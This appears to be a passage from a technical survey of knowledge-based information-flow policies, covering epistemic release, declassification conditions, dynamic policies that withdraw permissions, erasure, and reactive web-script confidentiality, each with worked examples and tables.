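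Balliu and colleagues also state the requirement in terms of sets and call it epistemic release. It requires the permitted uncertainty to be a subset of the observer's uncertainty, which is the knowledge set. The permitted uncertainty is the set of secrets that agree with the actual one on every expression released so far.

"So far" needs a precise meaning because the flags can change while the trace stays the same, as they do between the third and fourth rows. Epistemic release counts only the flags that are set at every point of the run with a given trace. Since flags never go back to false, these are the flags set at the earliest such point. At that point, the subset condition is equivalent to ESPM for the flagged expressions. Later points with the same trace may have more flags set. The flag formula then requires ESPM for a larger set of expressions, which follows from ESPM for the smaller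 set. The two versions therefore accept the same programs.

It also follows that a flag set after the output comes too late. The program `out(h); r_h := true` fails at the point between its two statements.

Balliu and colleagues present epistemic release as close in spirit to gradual release, but it is more lenient about timing. The program `r_h := true; out(0); out(h)` satisfies the flag formula because the flag stays set. Like localized delimited release, the formula forbids release before a given place, whereas gradual release allows it only at that place. To express the stricter condition, a formula would have to compare the knowledge sets just before and just after an event, but ESPM concerns one point at a time.

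The formula limits what information a program may release. In the paper's example, a log-in routine compares part of a password's hash with the user's input and outputs the result, which is all the policy releases. If the program then also outputs the remainder when the whole hash is divided by 3, it violates the policy, wherever the programmer sets the flag. Passwords with hashes 5 and 6 both fail to match the input 9, so the comparison gives the same result for both, but the remainders, 2 and 0, distinguish them.

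Flags put part of the policy back into the program, even though Balliu and colleagues set out to separate the two. Banerjee and colleagues complain that marks on single statements are fragile, because code changes often, and have no clear meaning apart from the code. *Toward Specifying and Validating Cross-Domain Policies* (Hicks, Swamy and Tsang, 2007) describes a coarser alternative, in which each person's policy lists the whole functions they trust to release their data. Alice might trust a password checker to make its results public, while her doctor does not. An analyst can then see every permitted route for release without reading the program.

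### Conditions instead of flags

A policy can specify when a release may happen without annotations in the code if it refers to the program's own behavior. Balliu and colleagues write such a policy as a set of pairs, each with a condition and a released fact. The observer may learn the fact from the moment the condition first holds. A condition on values that change, such as "the customer has paid", determines how early in a run the release may happen. A condition on initial values, such as "the salary is below a certain limit", determines in which runs it may happen.

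For each subset of the pairs, the policy contains one formula:

ESPM(the facts in the subset) W (the condition of some pair outside the subset)

With two pairs, (C1, D1) and (C2, D2), there are four formulas:

| Pairs in the subset | Formula |
|---|---|
| none | ESPM(∅) W (C1 or C2) |
| (C1, D1) | ESPM({D1}) W C2 |
| (C2, D2) | ESPM({D2}) W C1 |
| both | G(ESPM({D1, D2})) |

Suppose C1 becomes true during a run and C2 never does. Until C1 is true, the formula in the top row forbids the observer to learn anything. When C1 becomes true, that formula and the one for (C2, D2) stop applying. The formula for (C1, D1) still applies for the rest of the run, so the observer may learn only D1.

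If the policy consisted of the top formula alone, nothing would restrict the program after C1, and it could output D1, D2 and every other secret. Whoever writes a policy does not know in which order the conditions will become true, or whether they all will, so the policy needs a formula for every set of conditions that may have been met. At any point, the formula that matters is the one whose subset contains exactly the pairs whose conditions have been true. The formulas for larger subsets are weaker, and all the others have expired.

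The number of formulas doubles with each pair, so ten pairs need 1,024. The doubling occurs because this logic has no operators for the past. The formulas use W to record that a condition has been true, since a formula that has expired stays expired even if the condition becomes false again. With an operator for "C has been true", a single formula under G would be enough.

Balliu and colleagues prove that their version is equivalent to a comparison of runs. For any point of a run, every other run that starts with the same public values and agrees on the facts released by that point must have a point with the same trace. The flags are a special case. If each condition is a flag r_e and its fact is e, the pairs impose the same requirement as the flag formula, because a flag stays true once it becomes true.

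### A payment worked through

Balliu and colleagues illustrate the pairs with a program that sells data. With its tests turned round, it is:

```
while cost > paid do paid := paid + note;
if cost <= max then out(paid) else out("ok");
out(data)
```

The customer feeds in notes until they cover the cost. The initial values of `paid`, `note` and `max` are public, and `cost` and `data` are secret. The policy has three pairs:

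| Condition | Released fact |
|---|---|
| true | whether cost > max |
| cost ≤ max | cost |
| paid ≥ cost | data |

Let `paid` start at 0, let each note be worth 5, and let `max` be 20. The cost can be any whole number from 1 to 30, and the data can be any digit. The data is 7 in all the runs below.

If the cost is 12, three notes bring `paid` to 15, and the program outputs 15 and then 7. If the cost is 25, five notes cover it, and the program outputs "ok" and then 7 because the cost exceeds 20. If the cost is 30, six notes cover it, and the output is the same as for 25.

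Three pairs give eight formulas. Four of them expire at once, because the condition "true" stands after their W. The other four are:

- ESPM({cost > max}) W (cost ≤ max or paid ≥ cost)
- ESPM({cost > max, cost}) W (paid ≥ cost)
- ESPM({cost > max, data}) W (cost ≤ max)
- G(ESPM({cost > max, cost, data}))

The last one holds for every program, because it releases both secrets. Since `max` is public, anyone who knows the cost also knows whether it exceeds `max`, so the table shortens {cost > max, cost} to {cost}.

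| Cost | Point | Trace | ESPM must hold for | The policy leaves open | Knowledge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | while paying | empty | {cost} | cost 12, any data | cost 1–30, any data |
| 12 | `paid` is 15 | empty | {cost, data} | cost 12, data 7 | cost 1–30, any data |
| 12 | after the first output | 15 | {cost, data} | cost 12, data 7 | cost 11–15, any data |
| 12 | after the second output | 15, 7 | {cost, data} | cost 12, data 7 | cost 11–15, data 7 |
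| 25 or 30 | while paying | empty | {cost > max} | cost 21–30, any data | cost 1–30, any data |
| 25 or 30 | `paid` covers the cost | empty | {cost > max, data} | cost 21–30, data 7 | cost 1–30, any data |
| 25 or 30 | after the first output | ok | {cost > max, data} | cost 21–30, data 7 | cost 21–30, any data |
| 25 or 30 | after the second output | ok, 7 | {cost > max, data} | cost 21–30, data 7 | cost 21–30, data 7 |

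The program complies because, in every row, the knowledge set contains all the values that the policy requires to remain possible for the observer. For the cheap item, the program reveals less than the policy allows, because every cost from 11 to 15 leads to the output 15. For the expensive items, it reveals exactly as much as the policy allows. If it output `paid` instead of "ok", costs of 25 and 30 would produce the outputs 25 and 30, so the observer could tell them apart and the program would violate the policy.

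The result depends on what the observer can see. A cost of 30 takes one more loop iteration than a cost of 25, so an observer who can count steps or watch `paid` change could distinguish the two even though the outputs are the same.

The protection a policy gives also depends on whether its variables mean what their names suggest. The program `paid := cost; out(data)` complies with the policy although nobody has paid anything, because the formula refers only to the variable `paid`. Somebody has to make sure separately that `paid` matches the money received.

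### A condition can itself be a release

The pair that always releases "cost > max" looks unnecessary. The policy already allows the program to show a cost of up to 20, and the author apparently wants to reveal nothing about higher costs. Suppose the author deletes that pair.

In the run with cost 12, nothing changes, because the policy still releases the cost. In the run with cost 25, no condition is true at the start, so ESPM(∅) must hold. Once `paid` reaches 25, the requirement becomes ESPM({data}), under which every cost from 1 to 30 must remain possible with data 7. Then the program outputs "ok", and only the costs from 21 to 30 remain possible. A cost of 12 should still be possible but is not, so the program violates the policy.

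The "ok" reveals that the item is not cheap, because a cheap item would have led to a number. In general, if a rule permits releasing a secret only when it is small, and the program visibly treats the two cases differently, the observer learns whether the secret is small. The policy therefore has to list the condition as a released fact, as the original policy does.

There is one way to use the permission without revealing the condition, which is to output nothing when the condition is false. The program `if cost <= max then out(cost) else skip` satisfies the policy that consists only of the pair (cost ≤ max, cost). With a cost of 25 it outputs nothing, so an observer of outputs learns nothing. If the program also outputs a final "done" in both cases, it violates the policy.

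The condition "paid ≥ cost" also depends on the secret cost, but it does not need its own pair here because every run in the example eventually meets it, and the observer has no clock to tell how long that took.

### Labels with conditions, and locks

Balliu and colleagues modelled their pairs on *Security Policies for Downgrading* (2004), in which Chong and Myers give each piece of data a label containing a condition for its release. In an example from Hicks and colleagues, a document's label classifies it as secret until 2010 and as unclassified from then on. When the program tries to declassify the document, it succeeds only if the year is 2010 or later.

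Chong and Myers proved that programs that pass their type checker satisfy "noninterference until" the conditions are met. Banerjee and colleagues object that this property is weak because it places no limit on what might leak afterwards. In the epistemic logic, it would correspond to the single formula ESPM(∅) W C. If C is "paid ≥ cost", a program that takes the payment and then outputs both the data and a cost of 25 satisfies this formula. The type checker still checks each later declassification, but the proven property does not cover them. The formulas for the other subsets supply the missing limits on later leaks.

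*Paralocks*, by Broberg and Sands, also lets a policy state who may learn something. A lock is a boolean variable that the program opens and closes. The label on a piece of data lists the people who may learn it and the locks that must be open for each of them. In a sealed-bid auction with two bidders, the label on the first bid might let the seller and the first bidder learn it at any time, and the second bidder only if the lock "the second bidder has bid" is open. Locks can also take people as parameters, so a label can let anyone who holds the role of bidder learn the data once the auction has closed.

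Their security definition extends gradual release. An attacker is a person together with a set of locks, and sees all data that the person could learn if exactly those locks were open. Whenever the attacker sees an event, the attacker's knowledge set must stay the same if every lock open at that moment is one of the attacker's locks. If some other lock is open, the knowledge set may shrink. A program is secure if this holds for every person and every set of locks.

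The sets of locks ensure that an open lock does not permit an unrelated leak. Suppose Ann may learn `y` only if lock 1 is open, she may always learn `x`, and the program runs `x := y` while only lock 2 is open. If Ann's set is empty, lock 2 lies outside it, so the definition permits her knowledge to change. If her set contains lock 2, no open lock lies outside it, so her knowledge must not change. The assignment does change it, because she can see `x` but not `y`, so the program is insecure.

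Like gradual release, Paralocks does not limit how much of a secret is released once the right lock is open. In a fuller version of the auction, the seller sets a secret reserve price, and a lock opens when the auction has ended and the highest bid has met the reserve. If the reserve is 100 and the highest bid is 120, the sale reveals only that the reserve is at most 120, but the label on the reserve price still lets the bidders learn that it is exactly 100. A pair in the style of Balliu and colleagues could release just the fact that the highest bid covers the reserve.

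Whether this lock opens depends on the secret reserve price, so a bidder who can find out the lock's state learns something about the price, just as the buyer in the payment program learns something from "ok". Broberg and Sands therefore give locks labels of their own. They keep locks boolean so that a type system can check programs against the labels, and they rely on a separate proof to show that each lock opens at the right time. A Paralocks program can also close a lock, whereas a permission granted by one of the pairs lasts until the end of the run.

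## Stating that a permission has been withdrawn

When a subscription ends or an employee leaves a company, someone loses a right to information. Researchers call a policy dynamic if such rights can change during a run. The difficult changes are the ones that make the policy stricter.

Closing a lock in Paralocks is a weak way to withdraw a permission, because the program may keep repeating a secret it has already output. The observer's knowledge set must not shrink while the lock is closed, but repeating the secret does not shrink it.

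Requiring ignorance after the withdrawal has the opposite problem. Suppose the only secret is which film a service is streaming, and the flag `s` is true while a customer has a subscription. The formula G(s or ESP) means that she must consider every film possible whenever she has no subscription. But once a customer with perfect recall has watched the film, ESP is false for the rest of the run, so the program violates the formula as soon as `s` becomes false, even if it never outputs anything again.

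### Three conditions and three observers

Let p be the set of secrets that the current policy requires the observer to consider possible, and let k be the observer's knowledge set, the secrets the observer does consider possible. Withdrawing a permission enlarges p, but k can never grow if the observer has perfect recall.

The containment condition from the earlier sections requires p ⊆ k at every step. The formula G(s or ESP) is an instance of it.

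Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, look only at what each output adds. Their learning condition is:

p ∩ (k before the output) ⊆ (k after the output)

Secrets that the observer has already ruled out no longer matter. An output may rule out one of the remaining secrets only if the policy in force allows the observer to rule it out.

Ahmadian and Balliu (2022), in *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, return to p ⊆ k but require the policy's author to specify the observer, and they split the check in two. At every output, the new k must contain p, and at every policy change, the observer's existing k must contain the new p. They call the second requirement policy consistency, and the two together form the consistency condition below. A program that fails the first check leaks information. If the second check fails, the policy contradicts the assumptions about the observer,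 because it is meant to protect something the observer already knows.

Ahmadian and Balliu study three observers. The first has perfect recall. The second has bounded memory and remembers only the latest m outputs; in the examples below m is 1, which gives a last-output observer. The third, the forgetful observer, forgets the contents of all earlier outputs whenever the policy changes, and needs no check at policy changes. They concede that nobody forgets in this way, but the forgetful observer lets them state that the new policy applies regardless of what people saw before. A former employee may remember a company's files and even have copies, but the company's system should still refuse to show them the files again.

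### The conditions at work

In these programs, `allow` and `withdraw` change the policy for one observer and are invisible to her. The film program shows the film again after the subscription ends:

```
allow(film);
out(film);
withdraw(film);
out(film)
```

The refusal program is the same except that its last line is `out("No subscription")`. The film can be a, b or c, and here it is a.

| Point | p | k, perfect recall | k, last output | k, forgetful |
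|---|---|---|---|---|
| after `allow` | {a} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |
| after the first output | {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| after `withdraw` | {a, b, c} | {a} | {a} | {a, b, c} |
| film program, end | {a, b, c} | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| refusal program, end | {a, b, c} | {a} | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |

In the salary program, Eve may at first learn about both Alice's and Bob's pay. Then Alice withdraws her consent:

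```
allow(alice); allow(bob);
out((alice + bob) / 2);
withdraw(alice);
out(bob)
```

Alice earns 40 and Bob 60, so the outputs are 50 and 60. The pairs below give Alice's salary first.

| Point | p | k, perfect recall | k, last output | k, forgetful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after both `allow`s | (40, 60) | all pairs | all pairs | all pairs |
| after the output 50 | (40, 60) | sum is 100 | sum is 100, or Bob earns 50 | sum is 100 |
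| after `withdraw` | Bob earns 60 | sum is 100 | sum is 100, or Bob earns 50 | all pairs |
| after the output 60 | Bob earns 60 | (40, 60) | Bob earns 60, or sum is 120 | Bob earns 60 |

The last-output observer has larger sets because she cannot tell whether the number she remembers is the average or Bob's salary.

The verdicts follow from the two tables:

| Program | Observer | Containment | Learning | Consistency |
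|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | perfect recall | rejects | accepts | inconsistent change |
| film | last output | rejects | accepts | inconsistent change |
| film | forgetful | rejects | rejects | leak |
| refusal | perfect recall | rejects | accepts | inconsistent change |
| refusal | last output | rejects | accepts | inconsistent change |
| refusal | forgetful | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| salary | perfect recall | rejects | accepts | inconsistent change |
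| salary | last output | rejects | accepts | inconsistent change |
| salary | forgetful | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Containment rejects the refusal program for a customer with perfect recall, although "No subscription" gives her no information about the film. The learning condition accepts the program because p ∩ k before the message is {a, b, c} ∩ {a} = {a}, and the knowledge set afterwards still contains a.

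But the same calculation accepts the film program, where the customer watches a film she no longer pays for. In the salary program, after Alice has withdrawn her consent, the learning condition still lets Eve work out that Alice earns exactly 40. This is because every pair of salaries that the last output rules out has Bob earning something other than 60, and the policy still releases Bob's salary.

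Ahmadian and Balliu's introduction gives a different result for one row. They say that the learning condition rejects the film program for a last-output observer, because they take her knowledge set just before the second viewing to be {a, b, c}. By their own formal definition, she remembers the film until another output replaces it, so the set is {a} and the program passes. An experiment in Li and Zhang's *Towards a General-Purpose Dynamic Information Flow Policy* (2021) supports this reading. With a last-output observer, the learning condition did not reject a program that shows a shop a credit card number again after the shop's permission has ended.

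### Why less memory could make a program less safe

Under the learning condition, the film program is secure against an observer who remembers everything but not against one who forgets. Bounded memory can have the same effect. Suppose the service shows "No subscription" after the withdrawal and then shows the film by mistake. When the message replaces the film in the last-output observer's memory, her knowledge set grows back to {a, b, c}. Seeing the film then shrinks it to {a}, which the policy forbids. The knowledge set of an observer with perfect recall stays at {a} throughout.

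Askarov and Chong point out this possibility, which is odd because one expects a program that is safe against a strong observer to be safe against a weak one. It arises because k appears on both sides of the learning condition. An observer with less memory has a larger knowledge set after an output, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. She may also have had a larger one before the output, which makes the condition harder to satisfy. In the film program, the second effect outweighs the first.

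Ahmadian and Balliu see the intersection p ∩ k as an unannounced change of policy. For the customer with perfect recall, the learning condition checks the second viewing against {a}, a policy under which she may see the film forever. For the forgetful customer, it checks the viewing against {a, b, c}, so the two verdicts differ.

The consistency condition compares every observer's knowledge set with the same p. A weaker observer's knowledge set contains the perfect-recall observer's, because anyone who matches the whole trace also matches the part the weaker observer remembers. If the smaller set contains p, so does the larger one. Ahmadian and Balliu use this to prove that a program that passes for perfect recall also passes for bounded memory of any size and for the forgetful observer. The film program is no longer a counterexample, because it already fails for perfect recall at the withdrawal.

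A policy writer can repair an inconsistent policy change by replacing the new p with p ∩ k. All three programs then pass for perfect recall, as they do under the learning condition, but the concession is now explicit. The repaired film policy lets the customer see the film for good, and the repaired salary policy releases Alice's salary. Such a repair is not always acceptable. Ahmadian and Balliu also modelled a social network and checked it with their tool DynCoVer. When one user stops following another, the withdrawal is inconsistent for perfect recall because the former follower has already read some posts. They reject a repair here because the former follower should not be able to open the old posts again.

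Under the consistency condition, a policy that withdraws access to anything an observer with perfect recall has already seen is inconsistent, even if the program stops immediately afterwards. In practice, this pushes people who write such policies towards the forgetful observer. But that observer does not fit the logic of knowledge perfectly, because she can violate negative introspection. Suppose a program outputs `h` twice and then 0, and another secret decides whether the withdrawal comes before or after the second `h`. If it comes after, the observer has forgotten both copies by the end of the run and does not know whether `h` was 3. But she considers it possible that the withdrawal came earlier, in which case she would remember one copy and might know that `h` was 3. So she does not know that she does not know it.

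### Flows on which reasonable people disagree

A condition can also be right for one application and wrong for another. In *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015) collect four kinds of flow that published conditions treat differently, which they call facets. For each facet, they give one setting where the flow seems harmless and one where it seems wrong.

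| Facet | Seems harmless | Seems wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time-transitive flow: a secret moves from A to B and later from B to C, although it was never allowed to move from A to C | A website cleans a user's input for one kind of attack, then for another, and stores it in a database | A hospital receives a patient's data during treatment, and a doctor who joins after the patient has left reads it |
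| Replay: the program repeats a release after the permission has ended | The military receives a file again that it was once given | A program writes a credit card number to a log again after someone has cleared the log |
| Direct release: the program first uses a permission after it has ended | The recipient is an app that could have read the data from memory in the meantime | A salary appears on a screen that has never shown it |
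| Whitelisting: one rule allows an output, and another protects what it reveals | A program publishes an encryption key after the encrypted message | A report gives Bob's salary after the average of his and Carla's |

In both whitelisting examples, the program first outputs a combination of two secrets and then one of those secrets. Nothing in the code justifies accepting one example and rejecting the other, so if both have the same policy, no condition that depends only on the code and the policy can distinguish them.

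Replay has a weaker form, in which information counts as released only while the recipient still has it. A program could then write the card number to the log again if nobody had cleared the log. Even this is too permissive for a magazine subscription, where a lapsed customer should not be able to download an issue again just because she kept the old copy.

Broberg and colleagues conclude that designers should first decide how to treat each facet and then build a condition that matches. They found that this does not always happen. The designers of Rx, an earlier system for changing policies, meant to forbid time-transitive flows, but their security condition accepts them. The learning condition forbids time-transitive flows and direct release, and whether it allows replay depends on the observer. Ahmadian and Balliu's condition rejects the hospital example for all three of their observers,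 because the new doctor never saw the data while he was allowed to.

Since the choice of observer decides whether replay is acceptable, Askarov and Chong require security against all observers, including those with any kind of partial memory. Ahmadian and Balliu acknowledge that this makes programs easier to check piece by piece and with type systems, but consider it too strict where only one kind of observer is realistic. For example, a program that lets Alice take notes from a library book and keep them after she returns it fails the requirement, because an observer who has forgotten the notes learns something when Alice opens them again. Broberg and colleagues mention the objection that some of these observers are "wilfully stupid". They report that a definitive set of observers exists for the progress-insensitive version of the condition, but that finding a reasonable set for the progress-sensitive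 version was still an open problem. Van Delft, Hunt and Sands, in *Very static enforcement of dynamic policies*, give a progress-insensitive definition that avoids anomalies of earlier ones and reduces to comparing two runs.

### Erasure

Some withdrawals are meant to apply to the system's own copies as well. Under an erasure policy, a shop may use a customer's card number until the payment is complete, and must then keep nothing from which anyone could recover it. Li and Zhang contrast this with the library, where Alice loses the book but keeps her notes. They call a policy persistent if it always allows the program to repeat what it has already released, and transient otherwise. Erasure is transient, while most policies for revoking people's access are persistent.

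Suppose the card number can be 0, 1 or 2, and is in fact 1. The program sends the shop the number, the payment ends, and the program overwrites its copy with 0 and sends that. The program is secure, but the shop's total knowledge after both outputs is {1}, so containment rejects the program. Measuring the change in knowledge does not work either. If the program fails to overwrite its copy and sends 1 again, the shop's knowledge does not change, even though the program has revealed a number that it should have erased.

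Li and Zhang's definition, Dynamic Release, therefore measures what an output reveals by itself. It counts only the outputs that the observer sees while the secret is off limits. The knowledge gained from such an output is the union of the knowledge sets of all runs with the same number of these outputs and the same last one. If the program overwrites its copy, the output after the payment is 0 for every card, so the union is {0} ∪ {1} ∪ {2} and the program passes. If the copy remains, only card 1 produces the output 1, so the union is {1}. The program then fails a transient policy, which requires {0, 1, 2}. It passes a persistent policy, which requires only the part of {0, 1, 2} that was still possible before the output, here {1}. The requirement for persistent policies thus contains the same intersection as the learning condition.

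The library example works the same way. Suppose the book has two pages, each 0 or 1, and Alice's notes contain the first page. If the book is (1, 0), her notes leave (1, 0) and (1, 1) possible. After she has returned the book, a persistent policy lets the program show her the notes again, but not the second page, because that would rule out (1, 1).

Li and Zhang tested Dynamic Release and five other conditions on 58 small programs, 35 from earlier papers and 23 of their own. Dynamic Release classified all of them as intended, while the learning condition with a last-output observer misclassified eight. The comparison favours Dynamic Release, because each program's policy is labelled as persistent or transient, and Dynamic Release is built around that distinction. Still, the result shows that one definition can cover both kinds of withdrawal once somebody has specified which kind applies.

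Their main objection to Askarov and Chong is that the same program can be secure or insecure depending on the observer chosen, with no guidance on how to choose. Ahmadian and Balliu regard that choice as the policy designer's job and want it stated openly. Dynamic Release does not avoid the choice either, because the policy's author has to decide whether the policy is persistent or transient. This settles much the same question as choosing between an observer with perfect recall and one that forgets.

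They do disagree about the number of outputs. Let `x` be 0 or 1:

```
allow(x);
if x > 0 then out(1);
out(1);
withdraw(x);
out(2)
```

Li and Zhang count this program as secure because the only output after the withdrawal is the constant 2. But an observer who sees a 2 directly after a single 1 learns then that `x` is 0, although the policy already protects `x`. Ahmadian and Balliu's forgetful observer remembers how many outputs there were, so their condition rejects the program. They argue that if the length of a trace reveals something, every continuation reveals it again, so forgetting it would make no sense. Dynamic Release also ignores runs that never finish and has only limited support for releasing part of a secret, such as its parity. Ahmadian and Balliu's policies can release the value of any chosen expression.

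### Who may change the policy, and on what grounds

Withdrawing a permission can reveal a secret, just as opening a lock can. If a clinic blocks a colleague's access to a patient's file only when the diagnosis is serious, the block reveals that the diagnosis is serious. Van Delft and Buiras (2015), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Dynamic Policies*, identified this leak and added a check for it to a runtime monitor for Haskell programs. Ahmadian and Balliu assume that observers cannot see policy changes, on the grounds that administrators usually make these changes inside the system. Their condition still detects the clinic's leak, but only when the program outputs the refusal.

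Dynamic Release had no method of enforcement until *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (Ching and Zhang, 2026) introduced a type system for it and proved that every program the type system accepts satisfies the definition. The type system prevents the clinic's leak by forbidding a program to change the policy inside a branch that depends on a secret. Each output statement lists the events that must have happened, or must not have happened, for the output to be permitted. If these conditions do not hold when the program reaches the statement, the statement does nothing. A shop's program with a statement that sends the card number after the payment can therefore pass the type checker, but the number is not sent when the program runs. For persistent policies, a program may output a variable again if it has already released that variable to the same audience and the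 variable cannot change.

Ching and Zhang implemented the system as an extension of the Rust language and used it to check a version of the voting system Civitas and a conference management system. The programmer has to write the lists of events. If a list is too short for the policy, the type checker rejects the program. If it is too strict, the program silently suppresses an output that the policy would have allowed.

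## Programs that take input and carry their policy in the code

In the original model of Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, a program takes no input while it runs, so every secret is an initial value. But servers and web pages keep receiving passwords, bids and key presses. For such programs, the knowledge set contains input histories, which are lists of the inputs that may have arrived.

### Which inputs, and in which order

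Balliu (2013), in *A Logic for Information Flow Analysis of Distributed Programs*, describes a run as a sequence of events, each sending or receiving a value on a named channel. A policy specifies which channels the observer sees and which to protect. Two points look the same to the observer if the events on her channels have been the same so far.

Protecting the values that arrive on a secret channel is not enough if the program reads the channel more than once:

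```
in(secret, x);
if x >= 0 then out(public, 1) else out(public, 2);
in(secret, y);
if y >= 0 then out(public, 3) else out(public, 4)
```

Suppose the observer knows that one input is 5 and the other is −5, but not which comes first. If the 5 comes first, the outputs are 1 and 4. The set of values that may have arrived stays {5, −5}, so a policy that protects only this set accepts the program. But the output 1 reveals the order, which shrinks the set of possible input histories from {(5, −5), (−5, 5)} to {(5, −5)}. A policy that protects the sequence of inputs therefore rejects the program.

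Interaction also lets the person who holds the secrets react to what the program sends. Balliu uses this example, in which `rnd` returns 0 or 1 unpredictably:

```
x := rnd(0, 1);
out(secret, x);
in(secret, y);
out(public, x xor y)
```

A user can leak a bit `z` by waiting for `x` and then sending `z xor x`, which makes the public output `z`. The program still satisfies a policy that protects only the secret inputs, because either value of `y` is consistent with any output. It violates a policy that also protects what the program sends to the user, because the public output reduces the possible pairs of `x` and `y` from four to two. An earlier example also hid a secret behind a random bit, but it was safe because nobody saw the random bit in advance.

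### Messages without a common clock

Messages in a distributed system can arrive out of order. For example, a program might receive a secret from a user, write it to her file and send "Done" to the observer. If the network may deliver the last two messages in either order, every secret can lead to both orders, so the observer learns nothing about its value. Balliu's condition accepts this program, but an older condition called separability rejects it. Separability requires that the secret events of any run can interleave in every way with the public events of any other, but here "Done" can never come before the secret input.

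Balliu's model has a parameter that limits how many steps apart two points can be and still look the same to the observer. She has an exact clock if the parameter is 0, no clock if there is no limit, and a rough idea of the time for values in between.

Several observers may also pool what they see. Suppose a program sends 0 to one observer and 1 to another. It always sends the 0 first if a secret bit is 0, but may send either first if the bit is 1. Each observer alone always sees the same value, but if together they find that the program sent the 1 first, they know that the secret bit was 1.

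The formulas now need a subscript to identify whose knowledge they describe. In an auction, "L₂(the first bidder's bids were v) W closed", required for every v, means that until the auction closes, the second bidder must consider it possible that the first bidder made any sequence of bids. "G L₁,₂(the third bidder's bid was v)" requires the third bidder's bid to stay secret permanently, even if the other two bidders collude.

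### Web pages whose scripts fake events

McCall, Zhang and Jia (2018), in *Knowledge-based Security of Dynamic Secrets for Reactive Programs*, study scripts on web pages. Each script consists of handlers, pieces of code that each run when a particular event occurs. The secrets are the user's actions.

In one attack, the user secretly presses a key from 1 to 8, and a script creates a single button whose name depends on the key. Clicks are public. When the user clicks the button, its handler sends the key's number to the attacker.

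Before the click, the knowledge set contains eight histories, each consisting of one key press. After a click on button 2, it contains only "key 2, then a click on button 2". Requiring the new set to contain the old set makes no sense, because the new history is longer than the old ones. McCall and colleagues instead require every old history to be the beginning of some new one. The program fails this requirement because "key 1" is not the beginning of the new history.

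Scripts can also simulate clicks. If a policy releases the user's location once she clicks "AGREE", a script can get the location without her consent by simulating that click. If a policy releases the average position of every two clicks, a script that fakes a click at position 100 and receives an average of 130 can work out that the user clicked at 160.

McCall and colleagues therefore compute each release in a separate module, which counts only real user events on elements that were on the page from the start. They prove that an attacker who fakes events and creates buttons learns no more than one who only watches. However, the module also ignores buttons that an honest script creates, so some harmless pages may behave differently.

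### Assumptions as permissions

Chudnov and Naumann (2018), in *Assuming You Know*, write the policy into the handlers as `assume` statements, which do not affect what the program does. Naumann's *Assuming You Knew* corrects their definitions. The statement `assume agree r` means that `r` has the same value in two runs. In practice, it means that the observer may now know `r`.

The main example is a program that surveys people on a sensitive yes-or-no question. A coin flip determines whether the program publishes a person's true answer or a random one, so everyone can deny that their published answer is the true one.

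```
on private input p:
  if ready > 1 then
    assume (r1 true in both runs => agree p);
    if r1 then o := p else o := r2;
    out(public, o);
    ready := 0

on random input r:
  assume (agree r);
  if ready = 0 then r1 := r
  else if ready = 1 then r2 := r;
  ready := ready + 1
```

The first random bit is the coin `r1` and the second is the random answer `r2`. The observer sees only the public output. The policy releases both random bits, and releases the private answer if the coin is true.

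Naumann's definition uses three sets of input histories:

- The knowledge set contains every history whose run produces the public events seen so far, perhaps followed by more.
- The progress knowledge contains those for which another public event follows.
- The release policy contains every history whose run lines up with the actual run. Two runs line up if they reach the same assumptions in the same order and the formula in each assumption is true of the two states at that point. Between assumptions, one run may take more steps than the other.

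A program is secure if the following holds at every public event:

new knowledge set ⊇ old progress knowledge ∩ release policy

The intersection plays the same role as in Askarov and Chong's learning condition, so a program may repeat what the observer already knows. Because the condition uses progress knowledge, it does not rule out leaks through the absence of output. The type system in *OblivIO* (2023) enforces a knowledge-based condition for reactive programs that also covers progress and timing.

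The table applies the definition to the survey program. Each history has three digits, for the coin, the random answer and the private answer. The progress knowledge before the output contains all eight histories. (Inputs that the program ignores because they arrive too early or too late do not matter here.)

| Actual history | Output | Release policy | Knowledge set after the output |
|---|---|---|---|
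| 101 | 1 | 101 | 101, 111, 010, 011 |
| 011 | 1 | 010, 011 | 101, 111, 010, 011 |
| 001 | 0 | 000, 001 | 100, 110, 000, 001 |

The last column contains the release policy in every row, so these runs are secure. If the programmer swaps the two branches, the program publishes the private answer when the coin is false. For the history 011, the output 1 then leaves 110, 111, 001 and 011 as possible histories. The program is insecure because this set lacks 010, which the release policy includes.

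The policy permits more disclosure than the survey is meant to allow. A version of the program that also publishes the coin satisfies the policy, although the observer then knows which answers are genuine. If the coin always came up true, the program would publish every genuine answer without violating the policy. Naumann notes that the guarantee also depends on the input being random, which the annotations do not express.

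### What was wrong in 2018

The published definition of the release policy used only input histories, not the runs they lead to. A history remained possible under an assumption if some program state satisfied the formula, whether or not the program could reach that state with those inputs. For `agree r` such a state always exists, because the actual state agrees with itself.

An assumption about program variables therefore excluded no histories and released nothing. In the table above, the release policy would contain all eight histories in every row, and the survey program would count as insecure. The definition worked only for formulas that refer directly to positions in the input. The paper has one such formula, for a packet logger that may publish bytes 12 to 15 of each packet, which hold the sender's address.

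The mistake broke the main proof, which relied on the policy excluding any history whose run violates an assumption. The correction, announced when the paper was presented in 2018, keeps a history in the release policy only if its own run satisfies the assumptions.

A second mistake went unnoticed for eight years. The knowledge set contained only the histories whose runs had produced exactly the public events seen so far. For example, a program might publicly output 7 after reading each secret input. Before the first 7, the possible histories have at most one input, because the program outputs 7 before it reads the next input. After the first 7, a history with two inputs is also possible, since the program may have read a second input and not yet output the second 7. So the set gains members when the observer sees an output, as if she had forgotten something.

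Naumann now includes every history whose run *begins* with the events seen. Every history is possible before the first 7, and every history except the empty one is possible afterwards. With this change, an output can only shrink the set of possible histories.

Naumann recalls that the 2018 paper gave no proof that outputs never enlarge the set, but the published version contains one. That proof adds later inputs to a history as though no visible output came before them. The main theorem did not rely on this property, which served only to confirm that the definition of knowledge was sensible.

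### Safety, a stricter condition that is easier to check

Checking security directly means working out knowledge sets. Naumann's alternative, called safety, compares the actual run with the run of each other history, one annotation at a time. It uses `assert` statements, which stand before every output and require that the two runs output the same value. For each history, exactly one of these outcomes applies:

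| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The annotations match and their formulas are true | no leak |
| An assumption is false | ignore this history, because the policy releases the difference |
| The next visible inputs arrive on different channels | ignore this history, because the observer sees the difference |
| The other run loops forever without a visible event | ignore this history, because the condition is progress-insensitive |
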